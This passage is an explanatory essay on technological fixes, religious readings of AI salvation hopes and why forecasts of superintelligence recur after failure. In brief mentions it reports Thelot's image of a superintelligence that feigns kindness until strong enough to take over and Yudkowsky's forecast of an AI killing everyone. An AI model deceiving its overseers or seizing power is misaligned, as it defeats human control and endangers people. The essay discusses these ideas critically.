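In 1796 Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protects people from smallpox. The vaccine then spread widely, but wiping out smallpox took a campaign that the World Health Organization stepped up in 1967. Its staff searched for outbreaks and vaccinated everyone near each case, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only people, its rash was easy to recognise, and a single vaccination protected for years. No other human disease has been eradicated yet. Two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, still hold the virus, and the Soviet Union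 once produced it as a weapon.

Crookes, a British chemist, warned in 1898 that the world would run short of natural nitrogen fertiliser within a generation or so. Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch had a factory running by 1913. Few inventions, if any, have kept more people alive. Germany also used the ammonia to make explosives during the First World War. Fertiliser that washes off fields now feeds algae that use up the oxygen in lakes and coastal waters, and soil bacteria turn some fertiliser into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Hundreds of millions of people are still hungry, although farmers grow enough food for everyone.

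Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and American factories were producing it in bulk by 1944. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, he warned that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant to the drug. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Researchers estimate that antibiotic-resistant bacteria directly caused more than a million deaths in 2019.

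Such a cure can fall short even without resistance. Penicillin still reliably cures syphilis, yet American doctors have reported over 200,000 cases in a single year this decade, and thousands of babies have been born with the disease. These cases persist because testing, clinics and early treatment are lacking.

Oral rehydration is the simplest of the four. Cholera and similar diseases kill by draining the body of water. The sick gut can't absorb plain water fast enough to replace what is lost. Sugar helps the gut take up salt, and water follows the salt. In 1971 the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran out of intravenous fluid in a camp for refugees from the war in Bangladesh, so he gave patients a drink of water, salt and sugar. The death rate fell from about 30% to under 4%.

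The recipe still had to reach people's homes. During the 1980s the charity BRAC taught over 12 million households in Bangladesh to mix the drink from a pinch of salt, a handful of sugar and some water. It paid its teachers based on how much the mothers remembered. Even so, fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhoea get the treatment today.

### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

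The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "technological fix" as a term of praise. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) begins with the difference between a technical problem and a social one. To build the atomic bomb, President Roosevelt had to persuade relatively few people. To slow population growth or stop drivers from crashing, a government has to persuade millions, many of whom would have to give up something they want now. Weinberg therefore asked whether engineers could get round a social problem by turning it into a technical one.

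Weinberg thought technology had already fixed two social problems, poverty and war. Marxists had expected to end poverty by redistributing wealth, but he argued that mass production made so much that even an unfair distribution left enough to go round. He also thought the hydrogen bomb had made leaders afraid to start a war, which preachers had tried to prevent by making people better. In an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he admitted that the fix for poverty had taken a hundred years.

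We can now check his forecasts. He said the most important new fix was probably the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that works for years once a doctor has fitted it. A woman has to accept an IUD only once, rather than decide every day to take a pill. The Indian government was providing five million a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. But many women had pain or bleeding and got little medical follow-up, and the programme lost their trust. Officials turned to sterilisation, which they forced on many people in the mid-1970s. India still has more than 20 million births a year, although the average family is now much smaller.

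Weinberg also expected huge nuclear plants to turn sea water into fresh water on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. The sponsors of the first large American plant, near Los Angeles, abandoned it in 1968 because it had become too expensive. Desalination eventually succeeded with membranes instead of giant reactors, and Israel now gets most of its drinking water from the sea.

He did better with safer cars, an idea he credited to the campaigner Ralph Nader. American road deaths per mile have fallen by more than three quarters since 1966. Seat belts, airbags and stronger frames explain much of the drop, but legislators also had to make carmakers fit seat belts and drivers wear them.

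Weinberg himself raised many of the objections that later critics made. He wrote that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold against small shocks but not large ones, and that they often replace one social problem with another. Putting a fix into use also takes social action. He concluded that technology would "never replace social engineering", but that it could make hard problems easier and give people more time to solve them.

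He also noticed that an attractive solution can make people take a problem more seriously. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if they hadn't already had nuclear power to offer. That is a good reason to be cautious about his own list, because he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which worked on nuclear desalination, and he ended by urging the government to have its laboratories work on social problems.

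Weinberg hoped that an Israeli desalination plant might calm the dispute between Israel and the Arab states over the river Jordan. Etzler had overlooked such disputes when he used river water as an example of something nobody would fight over.

### Three rules for telling when a fix will work

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for deciding which problems technology can fix. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has improved dramatically. The table applies the rules to smallpox vaccination and to Peru's laptops.

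| Rule | Smallpox vaccine | Laptops in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to the solution | The vaccine produces immunity whoever gives it | Learning still depends on the teacher, the lesson and the child |
| People must be able to judge the results by clear standards that few dispute | Vaccinated people stop catching smallpox | Test scores are clear, but people disagree about what a good education is |
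| Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists | Jenner improved on the older practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox, and later researchers made his vaccine easier to store and give | Teachers have no standard method that works everywhere for researchers to improve |

The first rule explains most of the difference. Sarewitz and Nelson point out that vaccines do well even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A laptop, by contrast, can't make up for a teacher who doesn't know what to do with it. Nelson's slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, describe education as a technology with a "weak core". He expects work that depends on skill and dedication to improve only slowly.

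The rules are easier to apply in hindsight. Penicillin would have failed the third rule in 1928, since doctors had few antibacterial drugs to improve on. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using the rules only to screen technologies, as one step in choosing between them.

Sarewitz and Nelson's prediction about climate change looks poor so far. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, they concluded that research should focus on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Such machines act directly on the cause of warming and don't require anyone to change how they live. But they still remove only a tiny share of the world's yearly emissions, while solar panels have become more than 90% cheaper since 2008. Solar panels also satisfy the rules fairly well, because their output is easy to measure and engineers have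 improved the same basic design for decades. The rules may be sound even though Sarewitz and Nelson chose the wrong technology, but the rules give little guidance because they can support either choice.

COVID-19 was a harder test of the vaccine example. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Vaccine Exception* (2021), Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar", because few technologies do so much good so simply, and wrote that the COVID vaccine "even trumps politics". Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) describes how, within months, political division and distrust were leading millions of people to refuse it, while many poor countries had too few doses. By the end of the year, the omicron variant was also partly evading the vaccines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Deus ex Technologica* quotes Francis Collins, who was retiring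 as head of the National Institutes of Health, as saying, "Maybe we underinvested in research on human behavior."

The vaccines were still an enormous success. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that they prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The first rule correctly suggests that a vaccine will work in the people who get it, but it doesn't predict how many people will.

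### Where the pattern breaks

Technologies have ended or greatly reduced particular problems, sometimes within a few years. The promises that failed were mostly about peace, equality or how people behave. The telegraph and the aeroplane worked very well, but governments used both in war. Most teachers taught much as before once their pupils had the laptops, and most students who started the lectures gave up.

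Etzler's and Strauss's predictions fit this pattern less well, because the technology itself fell short of what they promised. Etzler's machine barely worked, and nuclear electricity was never as cheap as Strauss said it would be.

A technology can still succeed when it depends on what people do. Oral rehydration required millions of parents to learn a recipe, and the smallpox campaign required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War. In both cases, somebody organised the change in behaviour instead of assuming the invention would cause it.

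Broader promises also seem more likely to disappoint. Jenner and Crookes each addressed one problem, while Strauss made five forecasts. If five independent forecasts each have a 60% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 8%. A technology expected to solve many problems is therefore likely to disappoint even when it solves most of them. However, ten famous cases can't show how often inventions succeed, and the four successes here are famous partly because they succeeded.

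Some technologies have advanced equality. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that when American states let young unmarried women obtain the contraceptive pill, more of them entered careers such as law and medicine. The pill, which Weinberg thought demanded too much motivation, made long training much less risky for these women, but they also needed changes in state law and professional schools willing to admit them.

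The hydrogen bomb may be an exception among technologies that were expected to bring peace. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. Fear of the bomb probably helped, as Weinberg argued, though nobody can test what would have happened without it. Even this fix depended on how people acted. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, but later said he had not been sure.

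## Is the hope of salvation by technology a religious inheritance?

Joseph Corn was making a comparison when he called Americans' faith in the aeroplane a gospel. But the historian David Noble wrote in *The Religion of Technology* (1999, first published 1997) that the technological enterprise was religious "literally and historically", because Western engineering and Christianity had developed together. On this view, an atheist who hopes AI will end death and suffering is pursuing a goal that medieval monks set more than a thousand years ago.

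### From Adam's lost powers to the Moon

In Genesis, God makes Adam in his own likeness and gives him dominion over the earth. Christians believed that Adam lost much of both in the Fall, when he disobeyed God. Early medieval thinkers saw practical skills as at best a comfort for fallen people, according to In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. Noble begins his account in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena proposed that the mechanical arts could help people recover some of what Adam had lost.

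In the thirteenth century, the Franciscan scholar Roger Bacon saw this work as urgent. The abbot Joachim of Fiore had raised hopes that a perfect age was near, and Bacon thought inventions would also help Christians withstand the Antichrist, the deceiver they expected before the end of the world. In the early seventeenth century, the English statesman Francis Bacon told researchers to relieve human suffering and win back Adam's dominion over nature. Some of his followers thought each advance hastened the millennium, a thousand-year reign of the saints on earth.

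Noble follows the idea through the Freemasons, who helped found engineering schools, to the United States. His examples there include Etzler's machine paradise and Samuel Morse, who hoped his telegraph would spread the Christian message. Wernher von Braun, who designed rockets for the Nazis and then for NASA, became a born-again Christian. Astronauts read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon in 1968, and Buzz Aldrin took communion after landing there the next year.

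Noble's chapter on AI discusses George Boole, whose algebra underlies computer logic. Boole thought that studying the mind brought people closer to God. The chapter also discusses the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who ranked AI with the creation of the world and the appearance of life. According to *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Fredkin taught courses on "saving the world" and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace.

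These examples show that religious people built technology, but not that religion made them do it. More than nine in ten Americans called themselves Christian in the 1960s. If the share was 93%, a crew of three chosen at random would all be Christian about 80% of the time. A 1998 review in The New York Review of Books criticizes Noble for giving no figures on how many engineers shared the beliefs he describes, and for treating metaphors as evidence. The reviewer suggests that the code name "Trinity" for the first atomic test no more proves Christian influence than the name "Apollo" proves that NASA worshipped the Greek gods.

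The reviewer also argues that if hope of the millennium drove invention, Francis Bacon's Puritan followers should have achieved more than scientists in France and the Netherlands who didn't share that hope, and doubts that they did. Noble's own earlier books attributed American technology to the demands of the Air Force and large corporations.

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, reverses the argument in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*. He thinks people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian society they had to show that their work was godly. He points out that the horse collar and the windmill came before Joachim. This is a good objection to Joachim's importance but a weaker one to Erigena's, since Europeans built their first windmills about three centuries after Erigena wrote.

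### The shape of an apocalypse

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci makes a narrower claim than Noble's, about a few popular books rather than a thousand years of engineering. He compares the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers lived under Greek or Roman rule and expected God to replace a wicked world with a perfect one. The table sets Geraci's comparison beside Noble's.

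| | Noble's technologists | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | People lost Adam's powers at the Fall | Evil rules, and the faithful suffer | Human bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| The break | A long recovery, more urgent as the end approaches | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon outstrip people |
| New bodies | People regain their likeness to God | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines, then virtual bodies |
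| The new world | Paradise restored | A new heaven and a new earth | A universe turned into one vast thinking computer |
| Who brings it about | People, following God's plan | God | The evolution of technology |

The dispute over whether the singularity is an event or a process has a much older counterpart among Christians, who disagree about how abruptly the world will be transformed. Postmillennialists expect people to gradually build a better world, after which Christ will return. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns suddenly and puts it right. Noble's engineers are mostly closer to the gradual view. Geraci told AI and Faith that AI writers match the Protestants in "rapture ready" parts of America, who expect God to take them up to heaven at any moment.

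Kurzweil fits Geraci's pattern only partly. He expects change to follow a smooth curve, and he thinks human life has been getting better for centuries, whereas the ancient writers thought evil was winning. Like them, he is dissatisfied with the human body, but the ancient believers mostly wanted better bodies, while he and Moravec expect people eventually to do without physical ones. Geraci explains in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* that the ancient believers objected to the bodies of sinful people, not to bodies in general.

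Resemblance also doesn't prove inheritance. Anyone who hates dying and imagines a cure will tell a story in which people's bodies are flawed now and will be better later. Showing that Kurzweil's version came from Christianity requires tracing how it reached him.

### A Jesuit in the family tree

Oliver Krüger, who studies religions at the University of Fribourg, has traced one possible route for this inheritance, notably in his book *Virtual Immortality* (2021). He separates transhumanists, who want to improve people with drugs, implants and other aids, from posthumanists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, who expect machines to take over evolution and carry human minds along.

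Krüger identifies Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, as a likely ancestor of posthumanism. Teilhard thought the universe had developed from matter to life and then to mind, and would end by uniting all minds with God at what he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler openly borrowed that name in the 1990s. Kurzweil's epochs also begin with matter, life and brains, and end with the whole universe waking up. When asked whether he believed in God, Kurzweil once replied, "Not yet." According to Krüger, Kurzweil doesn't say where his scheme of epochs comes from, so Teilhard's influence on him is plausible but unproved.

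Historians disagree about the earlier part of this history. The philosopher Karl Löwith saw modern belief in progress as the Christian story of salvation with God removed. Hans Blumenberg thought it grew independently out of science. An astronomer who noticed that each generation's tables were more accurate than the last could expect further improvement without having read Joachim. Krüger adds that many British and American thinkers never chose between the religious and scientific views of progress. Joseph Priestley, a minister and one of the discoverers of oxygen, saw progress as God's plan, carried out by people.

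Some transhumanists dislike the comparison with religion enough to avoid words that suggest it. Nick Bostrom, for example, prefers not to use the word "singularity", partly because of its nearly millenarian associations.

The likeness to religion is easiest to see in Kurzweil's hope of defeating death. His father died in 1970. Kurzweil kept his father's papers, and the family has used them to make a chatbot that answers in his father's own words. Kurzweil hopes to build a much fuller copy one day. That would bring his father back only if a person is a pattern of information that can run on any suitable machine, which is a philosophical belief that building the copy can't test.

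Kurzweil's hope for the living is easier to check, because official statistics will show whether it comes true. He expects that in the 2030s medicine will add at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. A 70-year-old with 15 years left would live about 21 more years if medicine added 0.3 years annually, and 75 if it added 0.8. If it added a full year, the remaining years would never run out, though the person could still die in an accident. So far, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found, life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen more slowly since 1990 than before, though new medicines could change that.

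### Seven movements in one word

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the hope to a more recent source, twentieth-century eugenics, which attempted to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that seven overlapping movements grew out of it. The letters of TESCREAL stand for these movements, which are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online community that formed around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

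Much of the evidence is about people who belong to several of these movements. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later led an Oxford institute where longtermism took shape. Yudkowsky moved from the Extropians' mailing list to research on AI. Gebru and Torres group together the people who want to build superhuman AI quickly and those who fear it, because both justify their plans with an imagined paradise or extinction. Gebru has called the result a "secular religion".

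The personal connections are real and explain why the same ideas turn up in so many places, but they don't show that the movements share a doctrine. Someone can give money for malaria nets because they save lives cheaply, without having any opinion about AI or eugenics. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Others object that some of the seven movements contradict one another. The thesis is also hard to reconcile with Noble's and Geraci's. If the hope of a perfected humanity comes from ancient scripture, eugenics may be another product of that hope rather than its source.

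### When the machine comes to judge

In traditional Christianity, God judges people before the world is perfected. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps* points out that the religion of technology has no last judgement, and Krüger notes that the posthumanists offer immortality to everyone, however they have behaved. Something like judgement returns in stories about hostile AI. According to the German Protestant paper Sonntagsblatt, this darker version is now more popular.

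In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes six stages that most apocalyptic stories share: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials are mass unemployment and upheaval, the threat is a machine that doesn't share human values, and the rescuers are the few engineers who can correct it. A superintelligence that pretends to be kind until it is strong enough to take over resembles the Antichrist. Thelot also suspects that the people saved would be those who could afford the technology.

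But the six stages also fit some true stories. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed to restrict the gases two years later, and the hole should close around 2066. That story has a spoiled atmosphere, a prophecy, a trial, a danger, a rescue and a restored sky. The chemists were right, so fitting the pattern doesn't show that a warning is false.

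Yudkowsky's forecast fits the pattern less well than the ozone layer does. He expects everyone to die if companies build superhuman AI with anything like present methods, with no better world for people afterward. Geraci wouldn't call that apocalyptic, because he reserves the word for stories in which a new world replaces the old. He says that most films about the end of the world don't qualify. Yudkowsky's forecast also involves no judgment, since the AI would kill the virtuous and the wicked alike to use their atoms for something else.

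### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Thelot concludes that because AI warnings resemble old prophecies, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as signs of ancient anxieties. This is the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into science. In 1965 astronomers announced that they had found the faint radiation that a hot, dense beginning should have left behind, which supported his idea regardless of his religion.

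A belief's origins do matter when the only evidence for it is that many people hold it. Suppose that 30% of technologists in a Christian culture would predict a paradise whether or not one were coming, because they grew up with the story. Their predictions would then not be evidence either way. Noble and Geraci give good reasons not to treat enthusiasm as evidence, but they don't undermine the arguments about r, computing power or bottlenecks, which anybody can check without knowing who made them.

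Defenders of these forecasts also argue that engineers can describe a mechanism, while a reader of Revelation cannot measure how soon God will act. This argument is strong for automated research but weak for copying minds. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and nobody knows whether a wiring diagram would be enough to copy a mind.

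Both forecasters and preachers have given dates. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 dates predicted for the end of the world. A better way to tell a forecast from a prophecy is to check whether evidence can change the date. *AI 2027* has revised its estimates more than once. Kurzweil has kept 2029 since 1999, which could mean that he is stubborn or that his first estimate was right.

Good and Vinge differ clearly from the apocalyptic tradition, in which a happy ending is guaranteed, because both thought humanity might die out. The difference is less clear for Kurzweil. He admits the dangers, but Geraci finds that he and Moravec treat the final transformation as inevitable.

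Responsibility may be the most important difference. In Revelation nobody can prevent the end of the world, whereas a company can decline to train a model. People who talk about the singularity as destiny ignore this difference, and the transhumanist writer Damien Broderick complained that such talk leaves many people feeling helpless.

Critics of technology use religious patterns too. First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* finds Christian images of the end of the world in the panic about AI and in calls for economies to shrink, as well as in Kurzweil. Noble ended his book by warning that the pursuit of salvation through technology now threatened human survival. His warning follows the old religious pattern of a prophet telling a sinful people to change its ways or perish. If following a religious pattern discredited Kurzweil, it would discredit Noble too.

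### Hopes without a Christian past

If the hope is a Christian inheritance, it should be rarer or different in countries without a Christian tradition. Geraci's main evidence comes from Japan. In Shinto, the native tradition, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When the first industrial robots arrived, some factories had Shinto priests hold ceremonies, and workers gave flowers. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura showed a golden automaton that looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, as everything does in his tradition.

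On this account, many Japanese people welcome robots as partners in the present world and don't expect robots to replace that world. That supports Geraci's argument, but his evidence comes from books, ceremonies and a few engineers, not from surveys. One exception is Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, who told shareholders in 2024 that he thought he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence. He studied in California, so he could have picked up the hope there.

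The Soviet space programme is a poor counterexample to Noble, though The New York Review of Books offers it as one. As a teenager, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of Russian rocketry, knew the librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Orthodox Christian. Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors by science, and that people would need to settle other planets to make room for them. How much Fyodorov influenced Tsiolkovsky is uncertain.

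The wish to defeat death is older and more widespread than Christianity. In the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the hero finds a plant that restores youth, but a snake steals it. China's First Emperor sent expeditions to look for an elixir of life in the third century BCE, and about a thousand years later several Tang emperors probably died from drinking elixirs that contained mercury. Zoroastrianism, the ancient religion of Iran, also combines a final battle, a resurrection and a perfected world, and some scholars think Jewish writers borrowed some of these ideas from it.

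Modern surveys don't settle whether the hope of salvation by technology is a religious inheritance, because none seems to have compared that hope across countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that 83% of people in China thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. So a Christian past isn't necessary for enthusiasm about AI. But the question concerned products and services, and a person can like a translation app without expecting it to save the world.

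### What believers have said about AI

In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It says AI can perform tasks but lacks the bodily experience, relationships and search for truth that belong to human intelligence. It warns that treating AI as a substitute for God would be idolatry, and that people who did so would be worshipping themselves. But it also describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation, an idea Erigena might have recognised.

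Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights during the industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. That November he told AI developers that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". He has also refused to allow an AI version of himself that would answer people's questions. On the whole he treats AI as a second industrial revolution, with familiar problems of work and power, rather than as the end of history.

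First Things accepts that the hope has Christian roots but argues, against Kurzweil, that the real singularity was the life, death and resurrection of Christ, and that nobody can engineer another. It relies on the French thinker René Girard, who claimed that Europeans invented science because they had stopped burning witches. The dates don't support this, since Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619, while his mother was facing charges of witchcraft.

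Other believers have found no conflict. The Mormon Transhumanist Association has existed since 2006. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein recalls that his teacher, an atheist rabbi, used to say there was no God but never promised there wouldn't be one later.

Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and explained how he thought AI fitted into Revelation. He told Mint that in about fifty years of preaching he had heard more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy. One pastor's account can't show what American Christians think, but he was answering questions his congregants had brought to him.

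Peter Thiel, a technology investor and admirer of Girard, read the same prophecies very differently in four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. According to press accounts based on recordings, he described the Antichrist as a future ruler who would win power by frightening people about catastrophe and promising them safety. He said the Antichrist's legionnaires included the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose research institute he had once helped to fund.

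Part of Thiel's argument is an ordinary political one, and reasonable, since a world authority strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere might be very hard to remove. But as a prophecy it can't be proven wrong, because any call for caution counts as a further sign. Thiel also has money in the industry that such caution would restrain. A shared scripture is a poor guide to what a believer will think about AI, since Hutchinson fears the machine and Thiel fears the people who want to stop it.

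## Why does the expectation return after each disappointment?

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration". The world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years since 1840, and Adams believed that technology as a whole, and eventually thought itself, was speeding up in the same way. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew only about tenfold.

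Adams worked from production figures rather than scripture, so a religious inheritance can't be the only reason the expectation keeps returning. Most accounts of the singularity leave him out, so later forecasters learned very little from his failure.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Since the 1990s, a group of mostly European sociologists has studied the effects of technological promises, whether or not they come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises supply much of the momentum in science and technology. Promises matter most before a product has shown any practical value, when investors have little else to judge it by. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduces a set of papers on the subject.

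Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a technological promise develops. Researchers announce that something is possible. Officials or investors who believe them provide money and expect results. The researchers then have to deliver, and their rivals feel they have to keep up. If the project fails, the laboratories and trained staff remain, and everyone has already agreed that the problem is important, so the same people look for another route to the same goal.

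Japan's Fifth Generation project went through this whole cycle. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. The machines were supposed to do this by applying rules of logic quickly on many processors at once. The ministry spent about $400 million and partnered with Japan's main computer companies.

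Other countries saw Japan's promise as a threat. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that America could lose its lead in computing. DARPA, the American military's research agency, began its own programme that year and spent about $1 billion over a decade. Britain started one worth £350 million. Both governments feared that Japan would build a Fifth Generation computer, though they had not seen a working one.

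By 1992 the Japanese researchers had made fast machines for logical reasoning, but the machines couldn't hold a conversation. Ordinary computers had also improved so much that few people wanted special ones. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. In the same year it started another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which still aimed for machines that could handle information as flexibly as people do, but used a different method that relied partly on neural networks.

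Most of the evidence for van Lente's cycle comes from case studies like this one, and researchers tend to pick promises that were already famous. These studies can't show how often promises fail or how many never found a sponsor.

Sound promises go through the same cycle. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and he later revised this to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat "Moore's law" as a timetable because each assumed that its rivals would keep to it, and this helped produce the growth Moore had predicted. The cycle therefore explains why people keep making promises, but we can't use it to tell which promises will fail.

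Some hopes never reach a date on which they could fail. In *Shifting tenses*, Brown (2006) explores the argument that people increasingly value science for what it may do rather than for what it has established. Parents who pay to freeze their baby's umbilical cord blood are buying this kind of hope, since very few families ever use the blood. Brown has also described how people who study or work in biotechnology, himself included, get thrown about by "cycles of hype and disappointment".

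### Who gains from inevitability?

A more cynical explanation is that predictions of superintelligence serve the people who make them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that technology executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they can prevent. The usual forecast, that human-level AI will arrive in five to twenty years, suits them because it is soon enough to justify enormous investment now but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect the people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their every movement.

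O'Sullivan's main example of money overruling principle is Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. OpenAI's board said it dismissed him because he had not been candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. This shows that investors and employees had more power than a board whose formal duty was to humanity, but not that anybody's forecast was insincere.

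O'Sullivan's example from regulation weakens his argument. He complains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strictest duties on the developers of very large models, but those are the companies he says spread the story to escape regulation. President Trump had also revoked the order almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared.

O'Sullivan is more convincing about repetition, which he thinks made early speculation seem like prophecy. He unintentionally provides an example when he writes that Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of machines that would improve their own design, although Ulam's account mentions no such machines.

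Without accusing anyone of bad faith, Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who call it inevitable. Altman, for example, described the coming change as "unstoppable" in 2021. Someone certain of this change would also have to be certain that intelligence doesn't require a living brain, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be only 73% sure of all three.

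Fisher and Severini think the belief can nevertheless help to make itself true. A company that expects its rivals to build a decisive technology has a strong reason to try to build it first, and its efforts then convince the rivals that they were right to hurry. This explains well why companies race, but racing doesn't guarantee that any of them will succeed, and none of the three governments that raced to build Fifth Generation computers did.

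Investors don't need to believe in inevitability either. If a company has a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worthless, the whole company is worth about $500 billion now, ignoring the years investors would have to wait. Nineteen out of twenty such bets would lose everything, and investors would still be right to make the next one. Repeated disappointment can therefore come from sensible bets as well as from deceit or foolishness.

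The usual reply to O'Sullivan is that some insiders warn against their own products even when they stand to lose by it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI and, the same month, signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, although OpenAI later let him keep them. A desire to sell AI does not explain either man's decision well.

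Requests for regulation are harder to judge, because a company can support limits in general while opposing specific rules. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models follow safety plans, arguing that such rules should be federal. A call for limits is more credible when it supports a specific rule that would soon bind the speaker. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Jakub Pachocki called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. By that standard, his call is better evidence of sincerity than a general warning, but weaker evidence than a cap OpenAI imposed on itself would have been.

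Selfish motives are also too easy to find. O'Sullivan thinks companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some executives of doing it to *obtain* regulation, which would protect them from new competitors. Each motive is plausible for some people, but warnings about extinction are poor evidence of either because they fit both.

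### Always twenty years away

Wishful thinking would be a simpler explanation. In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict an exciting technology will arrive at the latest date they could live to see. He named it partly after Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that each forecaster's date matched the year he or she would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

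Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law using 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these, and only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

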